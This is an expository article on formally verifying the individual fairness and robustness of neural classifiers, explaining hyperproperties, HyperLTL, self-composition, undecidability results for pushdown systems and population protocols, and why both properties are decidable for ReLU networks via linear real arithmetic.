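# Verifying individual fairness and input robustness of neural classifiers: which cases are decidable and which are not

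## Properties of pairs of runs and what it means to verify them

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving statements about a trained network for every input it could receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Two of the properties people most want to prove, robustness and individual fairness, concern similar inputs. Robustness means that a small change to the input, such as slight noise in an image, does not change the output much. Individual fairness means that people who are alike in the respects that matter receive the same decision. When either property is stated for all inputs, no single decision of the network can show that it fails.

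Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or decline credit applications. Two applicants have the same income, debts and payment history, and their forms differ only in gender. The network approves one and declines the other. Neither decision alone shows that the network is unfair, because a fair classifier could approve both applicants, and a stricter one could still be fair if it declined everyone with that income. The two decisions together are what violate fairness. *FETA* (2022), a paper on enforcing fairness in neural networks, recounts a widely shared allegation of this kind, in which a couple with joint bank accounts, assets and credit cards received different credit limits although their applications differed only in gender.

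### Runs, sets of runs and HyperLTL

The general theory of such properties comes from computer security. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model one execution of a system as a sequence of states, which they call a trace. Here, "run" means the same thing. A system is then the set of its runs. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set. For example, "the system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, and an inspector could check it one run at a time.

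A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. It specifies which whole systems are acceptable, so whether a run is acceptable may depend on the system's other runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring the mean response time over all runs to be below one second. This is not a trace property, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. Requiring the mean response time within each run to be below one second is a trace property.

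Defined this broadly, hyperproperties include every property of a system's behaviour, and no single method could verify them all. The useful subclass for fairness and robustness extends ordinary safety properties. A violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to k-safety, where at most k finite runs are enough to show a violation. Setting k = 2 gives the two-run properties. The credit example is one of them, since the two applicants' runs are enough to show a violation and no later decision can undo it. Some hyperproperties have finite violations but no such bound. For example, a system may be allowed to split a secret into any number of shares, but never to output all the shares of one splitting. For each k, there is a splitting for which a violation takes k runs to show, so no fixed number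 of runs is enough for all splittings.

Two-run properties matter because a standard technique, self-composition, reduces them to properties of single runs. It runs two copies of the system side by side and treats the pair as one larger system, so that a single run of the larger system contains a run of each copy. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfies a k-safety property exactly when its k-fold composition satisfies a certain ordinary safety property, which they construct in the proof.

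To hand such a property to a computer, one needs a language to write it in. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how a single run unfolds over time, with operators such as G, "at every step from now on". Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL to HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers "for all runs" (∀) and "there is a run" (∃), and labels each fact with the run to which it belongs. A short example, in the notation of Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, slightly adapted, is

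∀π ∀π′. (l(π) ↔ l(π′)) → G (o(π) ↔ o(π′))

The formula requires that any two runs π and π′ with the same public input l have the same output o at every step. Security researchers call this observational determinism. It rules out programs that leak a secret h through what an outsider can see, such as "if h = 0 then output 1, else output 0". If the secret is the applicant's gender, the public input is the rest of the form and the output is the bank's decision, the formula expresses the fairness requirement from the credit example.

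The basic facts in HyperLTL are true or false of one run at one step, so a formula can require two runs to agree on them but cannot directly state that two real-valued incomes lie within some distance of each other. Finkbeiner lists extensions of the logic to real-valued signals. HyperLTL also allows mixtures of "for all" and "there is", which several security policies need, but fairness and robustness need only "for all".

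### What a classifier computes

A feed-forward classifier passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each and applies a simple non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines a run of such a network as the list of values that enter and leave each layer. Since the network is deterministic, the input determines the whole run. "For all runs" therefore means the same as "for all inputs", and the temporal part of HyperLTL is barely needed.

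For example, a toy credit classifier takes as inputs income i, in tens of thousands of dollars, and gender g, coded as 0 or 1. It has one hidden neuron, z = ReLU(i − 2g − 3). The score for "approve" is z, the score for "decline" is always 1, and a tie means "decline". An applicant with i = 5 and g = 0 gets z = 2 and is approved. Changing g to 1 gives z = 0, so the applicant is declined. The income threshold is therefore 4 for g = 0 and 6 for g = 1.

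### Three properties side by side

In the table, f(x) denotes the network's scores for input x, class(x) the class with the highest score, and ‖x − x′‖ a distance between inputs. The subscript s marks an applicant's sensitive attributes, such as gender, and n marks all the others.

| Property | Formula | What varies | Runs needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x₀ | ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε → class(x) = class(x₀) | x only | one |
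| Global robustness | ∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | x and x′ | two |
| Individual fairness | ∀x, x′: xₙ = x′ₙ and xₛ ≠ x′ₛ → class(x) = class(x′) | x and x′ | two |

Local robustness is a trace property, even though it also seems to compare two inputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that one of them, x₀, is a fixed reference point. Its class, say "stop sign", is known before the search begins, so the property becomes "every input near x₀ gets the class stop sign", and a single run on a nearby input with another class refutes it. Global robustness has no reference point. An input x may have any class without breaking the property, and only a second input close to x with a very different output can break it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues,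 2026) describes the difference in terms of variables, with one unknown input when verifying local robustness and two when verifying global robustness.

The formula for global robustness bounds how much the scores can change between nearby inputs, but it does not require the inputs to have the same class. Boetius and Leue point out that if every two nearby inputs had to share a class, the classifier would have to assign the same class to every input, because any two inputs can be connected by a series of small steps.

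Individual fairness goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which required that similar individuals be treated similarly and assumed a measure of similarity for each task. The classifier may be randomized, and the requirement is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that two people's outcome probabilities may differ only as much as the people themselves do. The version in the table is stricter about who counts as similar and simpler to check. Both versions require someone to decide which differences between people are relevant, and a verifier takes that decision as given. A bank can trivially satisfy the formula in the table by withholding gender from the network, but Boetius and Leue note that this is not enough for fairness in the real world.

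The word "fairness" also has an older use in temporal logic, where it usually concerns scheduling. Under a fair scheduler, a process that keeps requesting a turn eventually gets one. Hardt, in slides also titled *Fairness through Awareness*, lists fair scheduling among other notions of fairness in computer science. Theorems about LTL "under fairness" use this older sense, which has nothing to do with discrimination in, for example, credit decisions.

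The toy classifier shows that local and global robustness can hold when fairness fails. Let ε be 0.5 and let the distance between two applicants be their largest difference in any attribute. Applicants within 0.5 of each other then have the same gender, because the codes 0 and 1 differ by 1. Around the applicant with i = 5 and g = 0, z stays between 1.5 and 2.5, so every neighbour is approved and local robustness holds. Global robustness also holds with δ = 0.5, since a change of 0.5 in income moves z by at most 0.5. Yet the classifier is unfair to everybody with g = 1 and an income above 4 and up to 6. Robustness and fairness differ here in which pairs count as similar. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) treats both as instances of a single property, "similar inputs lead to similar outputs", with different measures of distance.

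Fairness also has a local form. *FETA* describes a check that takes one applicant, tries other values of the sensitive attributes and looks for a changed output. Passing this check establishes fairness for that applicant only. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), a paper on training networks to be fair, points out that a network that is fair over the whole input space is also fair around each single input, but fairness around some inputs does not imply fairness everywhere. Below, "individual fairness" means the global property unless stated otherwise.

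Gupta and colleagues built monitors that observe a deployed model's decisions and raise an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. Because a violation involves two runs, such a monitor has to keep every past decision, any of which could form a violation with a later one. Monitors for group fairness, which compares how whole groups fare on average, can discard the individual decisions and keep a few statistics. An alarm proves that the model lacks the global property. Even without an alarm, the model may lack it, because the offending pair may not have appeared yet, and ruling out such a pair in advance requires verification.

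### From a pair of runs to one run of a pair

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) extends self-composition to neural networks. Its product network takes a pair of applicants (x, x′), sends each through its own copy of the classifier and outputs the absolute difference of the two decisions. The copies share their weights but have no connections to each other. The absolute value can be built from ReLUs, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Verifying fairness then becomes a reachability problem, that is, determining whether some allowed input makes a network produce an output in a given set. Here the allowed inputs are the pairs of similar applicants, and the set contains all outputs above zero.

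For the toy classifier, one can answer the question by hand. Both copies receive the same income i, one with g = 0 and the other with g = 1. Their decisions differ if i − 3 > 1 and i − 5 ≤ 1, so any income with 4 < i ≤ 6 is a counterexample.

Some existing verifiers can check individual fairness if they are given a suitably constructed network. Khedr and Shoukry, for example, passed their product network to PeregriNN, an existing verifier. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, write that methods built for local robustness cannot verify individual fairness because the property needs two copies of the network. That holds for a tool that accepts only a fixed reference input. Boetius and Leue generalise the product-network approach. They put a small hand-built network before the copies to generate exactly the groups of inputs to compare, and another after them whose output is non-negative exactly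 when the requirement holds. Any verifier that accepts networks with this more complicated structure can then check the requirement. They prove the translation correct but leave experiments to future work.

The remaining obstacle is size. Biswas and Rajan note that each ReLU neuron splits the problem into two cases, zero or positive, so n neurons give up to 2ⁿ branches. Two copies of the network have 2n neurons, which squares the worst case to 2²ⁿ branches.

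### Decidable, sound, complete, hard

A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct yes or no answer on every instance, however long it takes, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always ends with a definite and correct answer. Under these definitions, a class of networks has a complete verifier exactly when the problem is decidable for that class. Usage varies, however. Boetius and Leue require a sound verifier to report that a property holds if and only if it does, and they use "complete" to mean only that the verifier terminates.

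An undecidable problem can still have sound tools, since a tool may return "unknown" or run forever on the instances it cannot settle. For example, it is undecidable whether some set of runs satisfies a given HyperLTL formula once the formula combines "for all" with a subsequent "there is". Finkbeiner describes a method that searches for small finite sets of runs that satisfy the formula, then for larger and larger ones. If it finds one, its answer is correct, but it can never report that none exists.

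Tools can also be sound and incomplete on decidable problems, usually because their designers gave up exactness for speed. The tools that Fukuda and colleagues build on compute, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the difference between the two copies' values at each neuron. If the range at the output is narrow enough, the property holds. But the ranges are wider than necessary, so the tool may raise a false alarm by reporting a pair of inputs that doesn't violate the property. Suppose a crude verifier of this kind tracked only the difference between the copies of the toy classifier, and the bank took only applicants with incomes from 7 to 10. The values of z for the two genders would differ by 2, so the verifier could not rule out that one application fails. Yet both values exceed 1 throughout that range, and every applicant is approved. A false alarm is easy to detect by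 running the network on the reported pair.

A decidable problem can still be computationally hard. Khedr and Shoukry's verifier is sound and complete for ReLU classifiers, so the problem it solves is decidable. But they note that finding a counterexample is in general NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case, so in practice verifiers can time out. *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan's tool, splits the input space into parts and returns a counterexample, a certificate, or "unknown" if time runs out for each part.

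On GC-3, a network trained on German credit data with age as the sensitive attribute, *Fairify* found counterexamples in 194 parts of the input space, certified 6 and left 1 unknown. This settles whether GC-3 is fair, because one counterexample is enough to show that it is not. How many people it treats unfairly is still almost entirely open. *FairQuant* (2024), which presents a competing tool, recounts the result by individuals. *Fairify* stops at the first counterexample in each part, so the 194 parts amount to 194 known cases among more than 435 trillion possible individuals. The certified parts cover 2.985% of the inputs, and the rest is undecided. The number of people treated unfairly is also decidable, because a program could try every possible individual, but at a million runs a second this would take nearly fourteen years.

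The same brute force does not work when the inputs are real numbers. An algorithm can always determine whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a HyperLTL formula. Finkbeiner reports that formulas with only "for all" quantifiers can be checked efficiently relative to the size of the system, while each switch between "for all" and "there is" adds a further exponential to the complexity. On many systems with infinitely many states, such as programs with an unbounded call stack, the problem becomes undecidable. A classifier over the real numbers also has infinitely many states, since income alone can take any value in an interval, so proving that it is fair or robust may be undecidable too.

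## HyperLTL on pushdown programs and population protocols

Model checking determines whether a given system satisfies a given formula. For programs with an unbounded call stack, HyperLTL model checking is undecidable, but LTL model checking is decidable. The difference arises because one step of the HyperLTL algorithm for finite-state systems needs two copies of the system.

### The finite-state algorithm

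According to *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann, 2026), model checking on finite-state systems is PSPACE-complete for LTL and Tower-complete for HyperLTL. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is as hard as any other problem that can. For HyperLTL, the worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height grows with the formula.

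The algorithm removes the quantifiers one at a time, from the inside out. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) compares it to self-composition, because it introduces a separate copy of the system for every run that the formula mentions. As an example, take the leaky program from the previous section, which outputs 1 if the secret h is 0 and outputs 0 if h is 1, and the formula

∀π ∃π′. (h(π) ↔ ¬h(π′)) ∧ G (o(π) ↔ o(π′))

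The property requires that for every run there is another with the opposite secret and the same output, so nobody can infer the secret from the output.

1. It translates the part after the quantifiers into a Büchi automaton, which is a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. The automaton reads two runs side by side and accepts the pairs with opposite secrets and equal outputs.
2. To deal with ∃π′, it combines the automaton with a copy of the system, so that the second run in each pair has to be one that the program can produce. It then erases the second run from the automaton's input, a step known as projection. The new automaton reads a single run and accepts it if a suitable partner exists.
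3. To deal with ∀π, it builds the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the runs without a partner. It combines this with the system and tests whether any run is left. The formula holds if none is.

In the example, the run with h = 0 outputs 1, and the run with h = 1 does not. Neither run has a partner, so the complement automaton accepts both, and the formula is false.

The complement can be exponentially larger than the original automaton, so each switch between "for all" and "there is" adds an exponential to the complexity. A formula with only "for all" avoids this because the algorithm can negate the part after the quantifiers before translating it into an automaton, and then search two copies of the system for a violating pair.

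All of this works because combining, projecting or complementing finite automata yields finite automata, and because it is easy to test whether a finite automaton accepts at least one input. Infinite-state systems require more powerful automata, and the usual kinds lack at least one of these properties.

### Model checking is not satisfiability

HyperLTL model checking is decidable on finite-state systems, but it is undecidable whether a HyperLTL formula is satisfiable, meaning that some non-empty set of runs satisfies it.

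Satisfiability is also decidable for formulas with only "for all" quantifiers, though the answer is not very informative. If a set of runs satisfies such a formula, so does each run in that set on its own, so it is enough to search for a single run. Observational determinism, for example, holds trivially in a system with one run.

When "there is" follows "for all" in a formula, each run can require another run to exist. For example, a formula can require that an event p happens exactly once on every run, and that for every run there is another on which p happens one step later. Only an infinite set of runs can satisfy it. Formulas of this type can describe the computations of arbitrary programs, and Kuske and colleagues note that their satisfiability is Σ¹₁-hard, which makes it far harder than the halting problem. However, *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications*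 (2022) identifies restricted formulas of this type whose satisfiability can be decided by translating each formula into a pushdown system and testing whether that system has an accepting run.

Verifying a trained classifier is a model-checking problem, since the network is given. The undecidability of satisfiability therefore has no bearing on it.

### Programs with a call stack

When a program calls a function, the computer pushes a return address onto a stack, and recursion can make that stack grow without limit. A pushdown system models this with finitely many control states and one unbounded stack. Each step can read only the top symbol of the stack. *On Model-checking Pushdown System Models* (Pommellet, 2018) describes how to translate a program into a pushdown system by ignoring the data and turning each call into a push and each return into a pop.

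LTL remains decidable on pushdown systems. An LTL formula translates into a finite automaton, and a pushdown system combined with a finite automaton still has only one stack. There are infinitely many possible stack contents, but an algorithm can compute a finite automaton that describes all those from which the system can reach a given set of targets. Kuske and colleagues give the complexity as EXPTIME-complete, so some instances take exponential time. *Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (2009) adds that the time is polynomial in the size of the program if the formula is fixed.

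Pommellet proved, in work first published with Tayssir Touili, that HyperLTL model checking is undecidable on pushdown systems, even for formulas with only two "there is" quantifiers. The proof uses a classic problem about pushdown automata, which are pushdown systems that accept or reject words. For instance, a pushdown automaton can recognise the words made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, by pushing a symbol for each a and popping one for each b. No algorithm can determine, for every pair of pushdown automata, whether they accept a common word.

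The textbook explanation is that two stacks are enough to check the computation of any program. One can write a computation as a word that lists the contents of memory after each step, with every second entry written backwards. An automaton with one stack can check that entry 2 follows from entry 1 by pushing entry 1 and then popping it while reading entry 2. The stack is then empty, so the automaton has no record of entry 2 to check entry 3 against. It can check the steps from 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and so on, while a second automaton checks those from 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and so on. If both also require the last entry to be a halting one, they accept a common word exactly when the program halts.

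Pommellet merges the two automata into one pushdown system. In its first step the system outputs either marker 1 or marker 2. It then behaves like the automaton with that number and outputs the letters of a word, followed by an end marker f, repeated forever, if the automaton accepts the word. The formula is

∃π₁ ∃π₂. start ∧ sync ∧ end

Here "start" requires π₁ to begin with marker 1 and π₂ with marker 2, "sync" requires the two runs to agree at every later step, and "end" requires both to output f forever from some step on. The formula is true exactly when the two automata accept a common word, so an algorithm for HyperLTL on pushdown systems would decide whether such a word exists, which is undecidable. Each run has only one stack, but "sync" forces the runs to agree letter by letter, so together they have the power of a machine with two stacks.

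Robustness and fairness must hold for all pairs of runs, whereas this formula is true if at least one pair satisfies φ. It is false exactly when "for all pairs of runs, not φ" is true. Reversing the answers of an algorithm for the "for all" version would therefore decide the original question, so the "for all" version is undecidable too.

In Pommellet's construction, the negated formula requires that no run with marker 1 agrees with a run with marker 2 up to the end marker f. Any violation shows as soon as both runs output f, so this is a two-run property in the strict sense, like individual fairness. A program could find every violation by trying longer and longer pairs of runs, but no algorithm can always confirm that there are no violations, as a certificate would have to.

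### Stacks that move together

The proof works only if the two stacks can move independently. In a visibly pushdown system, each letter the system outputs determines whether it pushes, pops or leaves the stack alone. If two such systems output the same letters, their stacks always have the same height, and a single stack of paired symbols can replace both. The common-word problem is then decidable, so the proof above does not apply to these systems.

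HyperLTL is still undecidable on these systems. Pommellet's second proof starts from automata with two stacks, in which one letter can push onto one stack and pop from the other. Carotenuto and co-workers had already shown that no algorithm can determine whether such an automaton accepts anything. Pommellet builds a system in which each run simulates one of the two stacks and outputs the name of each transition it takes. The two simulations use different names, so a transition can be a push in one and a pop in the other. The formula requires the two runs to take corresponding transitions in the same order.

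Making the problem decidable requires restricting which runs a formula may compare. Kuske and colleagues describe a logic by Bajwa and co-authors whose formulas compare only runs that push and pop at the same moments. Model checking pushdown systems against this logic is Tower-complete, as is HyperLTL model checking on finite-state systems.

Partial answers are still possible without such a restriction. One of Pommellet's methods keeps a single run exact and lets the others range over a larger set that a finite automaton can describe, for example by tracking only the top few symbols of the stack. Since only one true stack is left, an algorithm can check the formula. A "for all" formula that holds on the larger set also holds for the program, but a pair of runs that violates it may include a run that the program cannot produce. Another method considers only pairs of runs that split into a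 limited number of phases, with at most one stack popped in each phase. The violations it finds are real, but it can miss those that need more phases.

### A stack in the specification

Kuske and colleagues consider finite-state systems and put the stack in the specification instead. Their formulas consist of quantifiers over runs followed by a pushdown automaton that reads the chosen runs side by side. Unlike HyperLTL formulas, these can match each call with its return at any depth of recursion. The results depend on the quantifiers and on whether the automaton is visibly pushdown, meaning the letters it reads determine its pushes and pops.

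| Quantifiers | Any pushdown automaton | Visibly pushdown automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Only "there is" | decidable in exponential time | decidable in exponential time |
| Only "for all" | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Both, and the runs in the first block control the stack | undecidable | decidable in n-fold exponential time for n blocks |
| Both, and the runs in a later block control the stack | undecidable | undecidable |

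A block is a sequence of quantifiers of the same type. Its runs control the stack if their letters alone determine when the automaton pushes and pops.

With arbitrary pushdown automata, a single "for all" is enough for undecidability, even though it involves only one run at a time. If the system can produce every possible sequence, then "for all runs, the automaton accepts" means that the automaton accepts every sequence, which no algorithm can decide for pushdown automata in general. With visibly pushdown automata, however, an algorithm can check all pairs or triples of runs, because the specification has only one stack however many runs it reads.

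The last two rows follow from the order in which the finite-state algorithm erases runs, starting with the innermost. If the runs in the first block control the stack, the letters left after each erasure still determine the pushes and pops, so the automaton remains visibly pushdown, as the next complement requires. Erasing a run that controls the stack removes this information.

Kuske and colleagues prove that no algorithm can overcome this barrier. For any pushdown automaton, they write a formula in which the outer run is a word and the inner run is a list of the automaton's transitions. The specification checks that the list is an accepting computation on that word, and it pushes and pops according to the list, so the inner run controls the stack. The formula "for every word there is such a list" is true exactly when the automaton accepts every word, and whether it does is again undecidable.

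### Population protocols

A system can also have infinitely many states because it can have any number of components. In a population protocol, identical agents with finitely many states meet in pairs and change state according to fixed rules. For example, suppose each agent starts with a 0 or a 1, and an agent with a 0 changes it to a 1 when it meets an agent with a 1. If at least one agent starts with a 1, every agent eventually has a 1. With a hundred agents the system is finite, but a proof that the protocol works has to cover every number of agents.

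*Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols* (Waldburger, Weil-Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) studies HyperLTL on these protocols. It considers only runs that are fair in the scheduling sense, which excludes, for instance, runs in which two agents could always meet but never do. Verifying LTL, which describes single runs, is decidable if the basic facts in a formula are the transitions that occur. The problem is then Ackermann-complete, so its worst-case running time grows faster than a tower of exponentials. LTL verification is undecidable if a formula can instead mention whether any agent is in a given state.

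The HyperLTL results use the version with transitions, in which single runs are decidable. Waldburger and colleagues call a formula monadic if it is a logical combination of parts that each mention only one run. Even monadic formulas are undecidable, including those of the form

∀ρ₁ ∃ρ₂. ¬(FG a(ρ₁)) ∨ FG b(ρ₂)

F means "at some step from now on", so FG a means that from some step on the run takes only transition a. The formula requires that if a run ends up repeating a forever, then some run from the same starting configuration ends up repeating b forever. The formula does not compare the two runs step by step, so the undecidability cannot come from synchronising them, which was its source for pushdown systems.

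The undecidability comes instead from arithmetic, where no algorithm can determine, for every two polynomials P₁ and P₂ with natural-number coefficients, whether P₁(x) ≤ P₂(x) for all natural numbers x₁, …, xᵣ. Waldburger and colleagues encode x₁, …, xᵣ and one further number y as the numbers of agents that start in certain states. One agent acts as a leader and chooses which polynomial to compute. Using nested loops, it can move at most P₁(x) agents out of the state that represents y if it chose P₁, or at most P₂(x) if it chose P₂. The protocol can repeat a forever only if the leader can empty that state after choosing P₁, that is, if y ≤ P₁(x). It can repeat b forever only if y ≤ P₂(x). The formula therefore holds exactly when, for all x, every y that is at most P₁(x) is also at most P₂(x), which means that P₁(x) ≤ P₂(x).

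The problem is decidable for monadic formulas without the operator X ("at the next step") on a simpler class, immediate-observation protocols, in which only one of the two agents changes state when they meet. The protocol with 0s and 1s is an example. Verification is then in 2-EXPSPACE, meaning that it needs at most doubly exponential memory in the size of the input. These protocols are easier to verify because if one agent can change state by observing another, so can any other agent in the same state, which makes the exact number of agents less important. Allowing X makes the problem undecidable, because a formula can then force two observations to happen one right after the other, and together they imitate an ordinary meeting in which both agents change state. The problem is also undecidable without X if the formulas are not monadic.

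For fairness and robustness, these results are weaker evidence than the pushdown proof. The formula above and the one that Waldburger and colleagues use for immediate-observation protocols both have a "there is" after a "for all", and negating either one does not give a statement about all pairs. Well-specification, an important "for all pairs" property of population protocols, is decidable. A protocol is well-specified if any two fair runs from the same start settle on the same answer.

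### Software with unbounded data

Ordinary software also has variables that can take infinitely many values. Programs with loops and two integer counters can simulate any computer, so even one-run properties are undecidable for software in general. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) therefore presents a sound but incomplete method. It handles properties of the form "for any k runs there are l further runs such that nothing bad happens between them". When l = 0, these are the k-safety properties from the previous section.

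Their logic, OHyperLTL, extends HyperLTL by allowing basic facts to be formulas about the values of variables, for instance that two incomes differ by at most 0.5. It also lets each quantifier specify at which steps to observe the run, so one can compare the outputs of two programs even if one takes more steps to produce each output.

Comparing runs that proceed at different speeds can easily make a logic undecidable. *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL* (2021) proves this for one such logic even on finite-state systems, with only two runs and no quantifier alternation. *Deciding Asynchronous Hyperproperties for Recursive Programs* (2022) proves that finite-state model checking is undecidable for another such logic, then restricts that logic to obtain algorithms, including some for programs with a stack. Beutner and Finkbeiner show that OHyperLTL is decidable when all variables have finite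 domains and the theory of the basic facts is decidable. An algorithm can then build a finite system that contains only the observed steps and check an ordinary HyperLTL formula on it.

For infinite domains, Beutner and Finkbeiner replace the program's exact states with a fixed, finite list of predicates, such as "x has the same value in both copies", and record only which of these are true. Verification becomes a game on this abstraction. At each turn, the verifier, the player who wants to prove the property, chooses which copies of the program take a step. The opponent then chooses among the abstract states that could result. If the formula contains "there is", the verifier also steers the copies that correspond to those quantifiers. They prove that if the verifier has a winning strategy, the program satisfies the formula.

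In one of the paper's examples, two programs compute the same outputs, but the first goes through its inner loop twice as often. If the programs run in lockstep or one after the other, no proof with linear invariants exists. The winning strategy runs two loop iterations of the first program for each iteration of the second. Then x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = 2y₂ hold throughout, and these linear equations are enough for a proof. In another example, the second program has to guess a number that the first will choose only later. The verifier lets the first program run ahead until it has chosen, and then picks the same number for the second. The paper's tool, HyPA, verifies both examples in a few seconds.

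The guarantee applies only to formulas whose quantifiers are a block of "for all" followed by at most a block of "there is", and whose remaining part is a safety property. The verifier can lose even when the property is true, because the predicates, which are fixed in advance, may be too coarse or because a suitable partner run may depend on choices the opponent has yet to make. For formulas with only "for all", building the game can take up to 2^(p+1) · 2^k solver queries for p predicates and k runs, or 8,192 for ten predicates and two runs.

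### The pattern to test on classifiers

Among these systems, pushdown programs are the clearest case of a second run causing undecidability. Checking properties of single runs is tractable, but checking properties that relate two runs is undecidable, even for "for all" formulas of the type needed for fairness and robustness. Two copies of a machine with one stack form a machine with two stacks, which is far more powerful. A feed-forward classifier has no stack, and its infinitely many states come from real-valued inputs. Whether a second run also makes verification undecidable for classifiers depends on what kind of system two copies form. In the product network of *CertiFair*, two copies of a ReLU network form a larger ReLU network.

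## ReLU classifiers with a fixed number of inputs: why both properties are decidable

Linear real arithmetic, a logic that can describe one ReLU network, can also describe two copies of it, because they compute the same kinds of weighted sums and case distinctions. An algorithm can determine whether any given statement in this logic is true, so robustness and individual fairness are decidable for ReLU classifiers. This argument requires rational weights, a fixed number of inputs and layers, and linear constraints that define which inputs count as similar.

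### From neurons to formulas

Variables in linear real arithmetic stand for real numbers and can be multiplied by constants but not by each other. The logic's basic statements, such as 2x + 0.5y ≤ 3, compare weighted sums of variables with rational constants. Longer statements combine these using "not", "and", "or", "for all" and "there is". For example, the logic can express the true statement that there is a third number between any two different numbers.

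In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) extends this logic with statements of the form N(x) = y, meaning that network N computes output y from input x. The extension makes specifications easier to write but adds no expressive power for ReLU networks, because every such statement can be translated back into linear real arithmetic, as Bollig shows.

The translation works neuron by neuron. As an example, take a credit classifier with two inputs, an income a between 0 and 4, in tens of thousands of dollars, and a sensitive attribute g, which is 0 or 1. Its score is s = ReLU(a − 2 + g) − 1, and it approves the applicant if the score is at least 0. The statement N(a, g) = s becomes

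∃z ∃y. z = a − 2 + g ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z)) ∧ s = y − 1

Here z is the neuron's weighted sum, y is its output, and the two cases in the middle define the ReLU. A larger network needs one such block per neuron, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that the formula's length grows only in proportion to the network's size. The same translation works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients. These include step functions and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

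### Two copies in one formula

For a property of pairs, the formula contains the translated network twice, with different variables but the same weights. In the credit example, individual fairness is

∀a, g, g′, s, s′. (0 ≤ a ≤ 4 ∧ (g = 0 ∨ g = 1) ∧ (g′ = 0 ∨ g′ = 1) ∧ N(a, g) = s ∧ N(a, g′) = s′) → (s ≥ 0 ↔ s′ ≥ 0)

Both copies use the same variable a, so the two applicants have the same income. Bollig's general version has a list of attributes that must agree and a formula for the allowed inputs, and it requires the same class to score highest in both copies.

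Global robustness needs separate variables for the two inputs. If the distance is the largest difference in any attribute, the constraints −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε link the two inputs, and the formula requires −δ ≤ yⱼ − y′ⱼ ≤ δ for every score. For the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences, Bollig introduces a variable zᵢ for each |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, defines it by two cases and requires z₁ + … + zₘ ≤ ε. Local robustness needs only one set of variables, since x₀ is a list of known numbers.

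Many other notions of similarity are also linear. For example, "the second income is within 5% of the first" is linear because 5% of an unknown income is a constant times a variable. "The two debt-to-income ratios differ by at most 0.05" is not linear, because comparing two unknown ratios means multiplying unknowns. Ordinary Euclidean distance is also not linear, because it squares the differences. Properties that use these nonlinear notions are still decidable, because Tarski proved that the truth of statements about real numbers is decidable even if they contain multiplication. Bollig notes that later algorithms take at most doubly exponential time.

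The variables here are real numbers, which matters because statements about natural numbers are undecidable once they include multiplication. The undecidability proof for population protocols in the previous section relied on comparing polynomials over natural numbers. Whole-number attributes, such as an applicant's number of children, don't make the problem undecidable as long as all constraints are linear. Bollig points out that the decidability proof for linear real arithmetic also works if the logic can state that a variable is an integer.

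Some versions of global robustness concern classes instead of scores. Requiring all nearby inputs to share a class is too strict, as explained earlier. Boetius and Leue describe a version that adds an extra class for "not robust here" and passes a pair of inputs if either receives it. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, considers a version that lets either class count when two scores are tied. A classifier can then have several classes if a strip of tied inputs, about as wide as the permitted distance, separates them, but Wurm considers such strips unlikely in networks from ordinary training. Linear real arithmetic can express both versions, so they too are decidable.

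### Why the logic is decidable

Bollig's proof uses Büchi automata and the same operations on them as the HyperLTL algorithm for finite-state systems. It represents a real number as an infinite word made up of a sign, binary digits, a point and infinitely many more binary digits. The number 6.5 can be written as either +110•1000… or +110•0111…, just as 1 can be written as 0.999… in decimal notation. An automaton for a formula with k variables reads k such words side by side, with their points aligned.

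1. The proof first constructs automata for the basic operations. One checks whether two words represent the same number, allowing for different spellings. Another checks an addition column by column, keeping track of the carry. Multiplication by a constant reduces to doubling and adding.
2. It then combines these automata according to the structure of the formula. "Or" becomes a union and "not" a complement. "There is an x" becomes a projection, which erases the word for x from the automaton's input. "For all x" is the same as "there is no x for which not".
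3. Once no variables are left, the algorithm tests whether the final automaton accepts anything. The formula is true exactly if it does.

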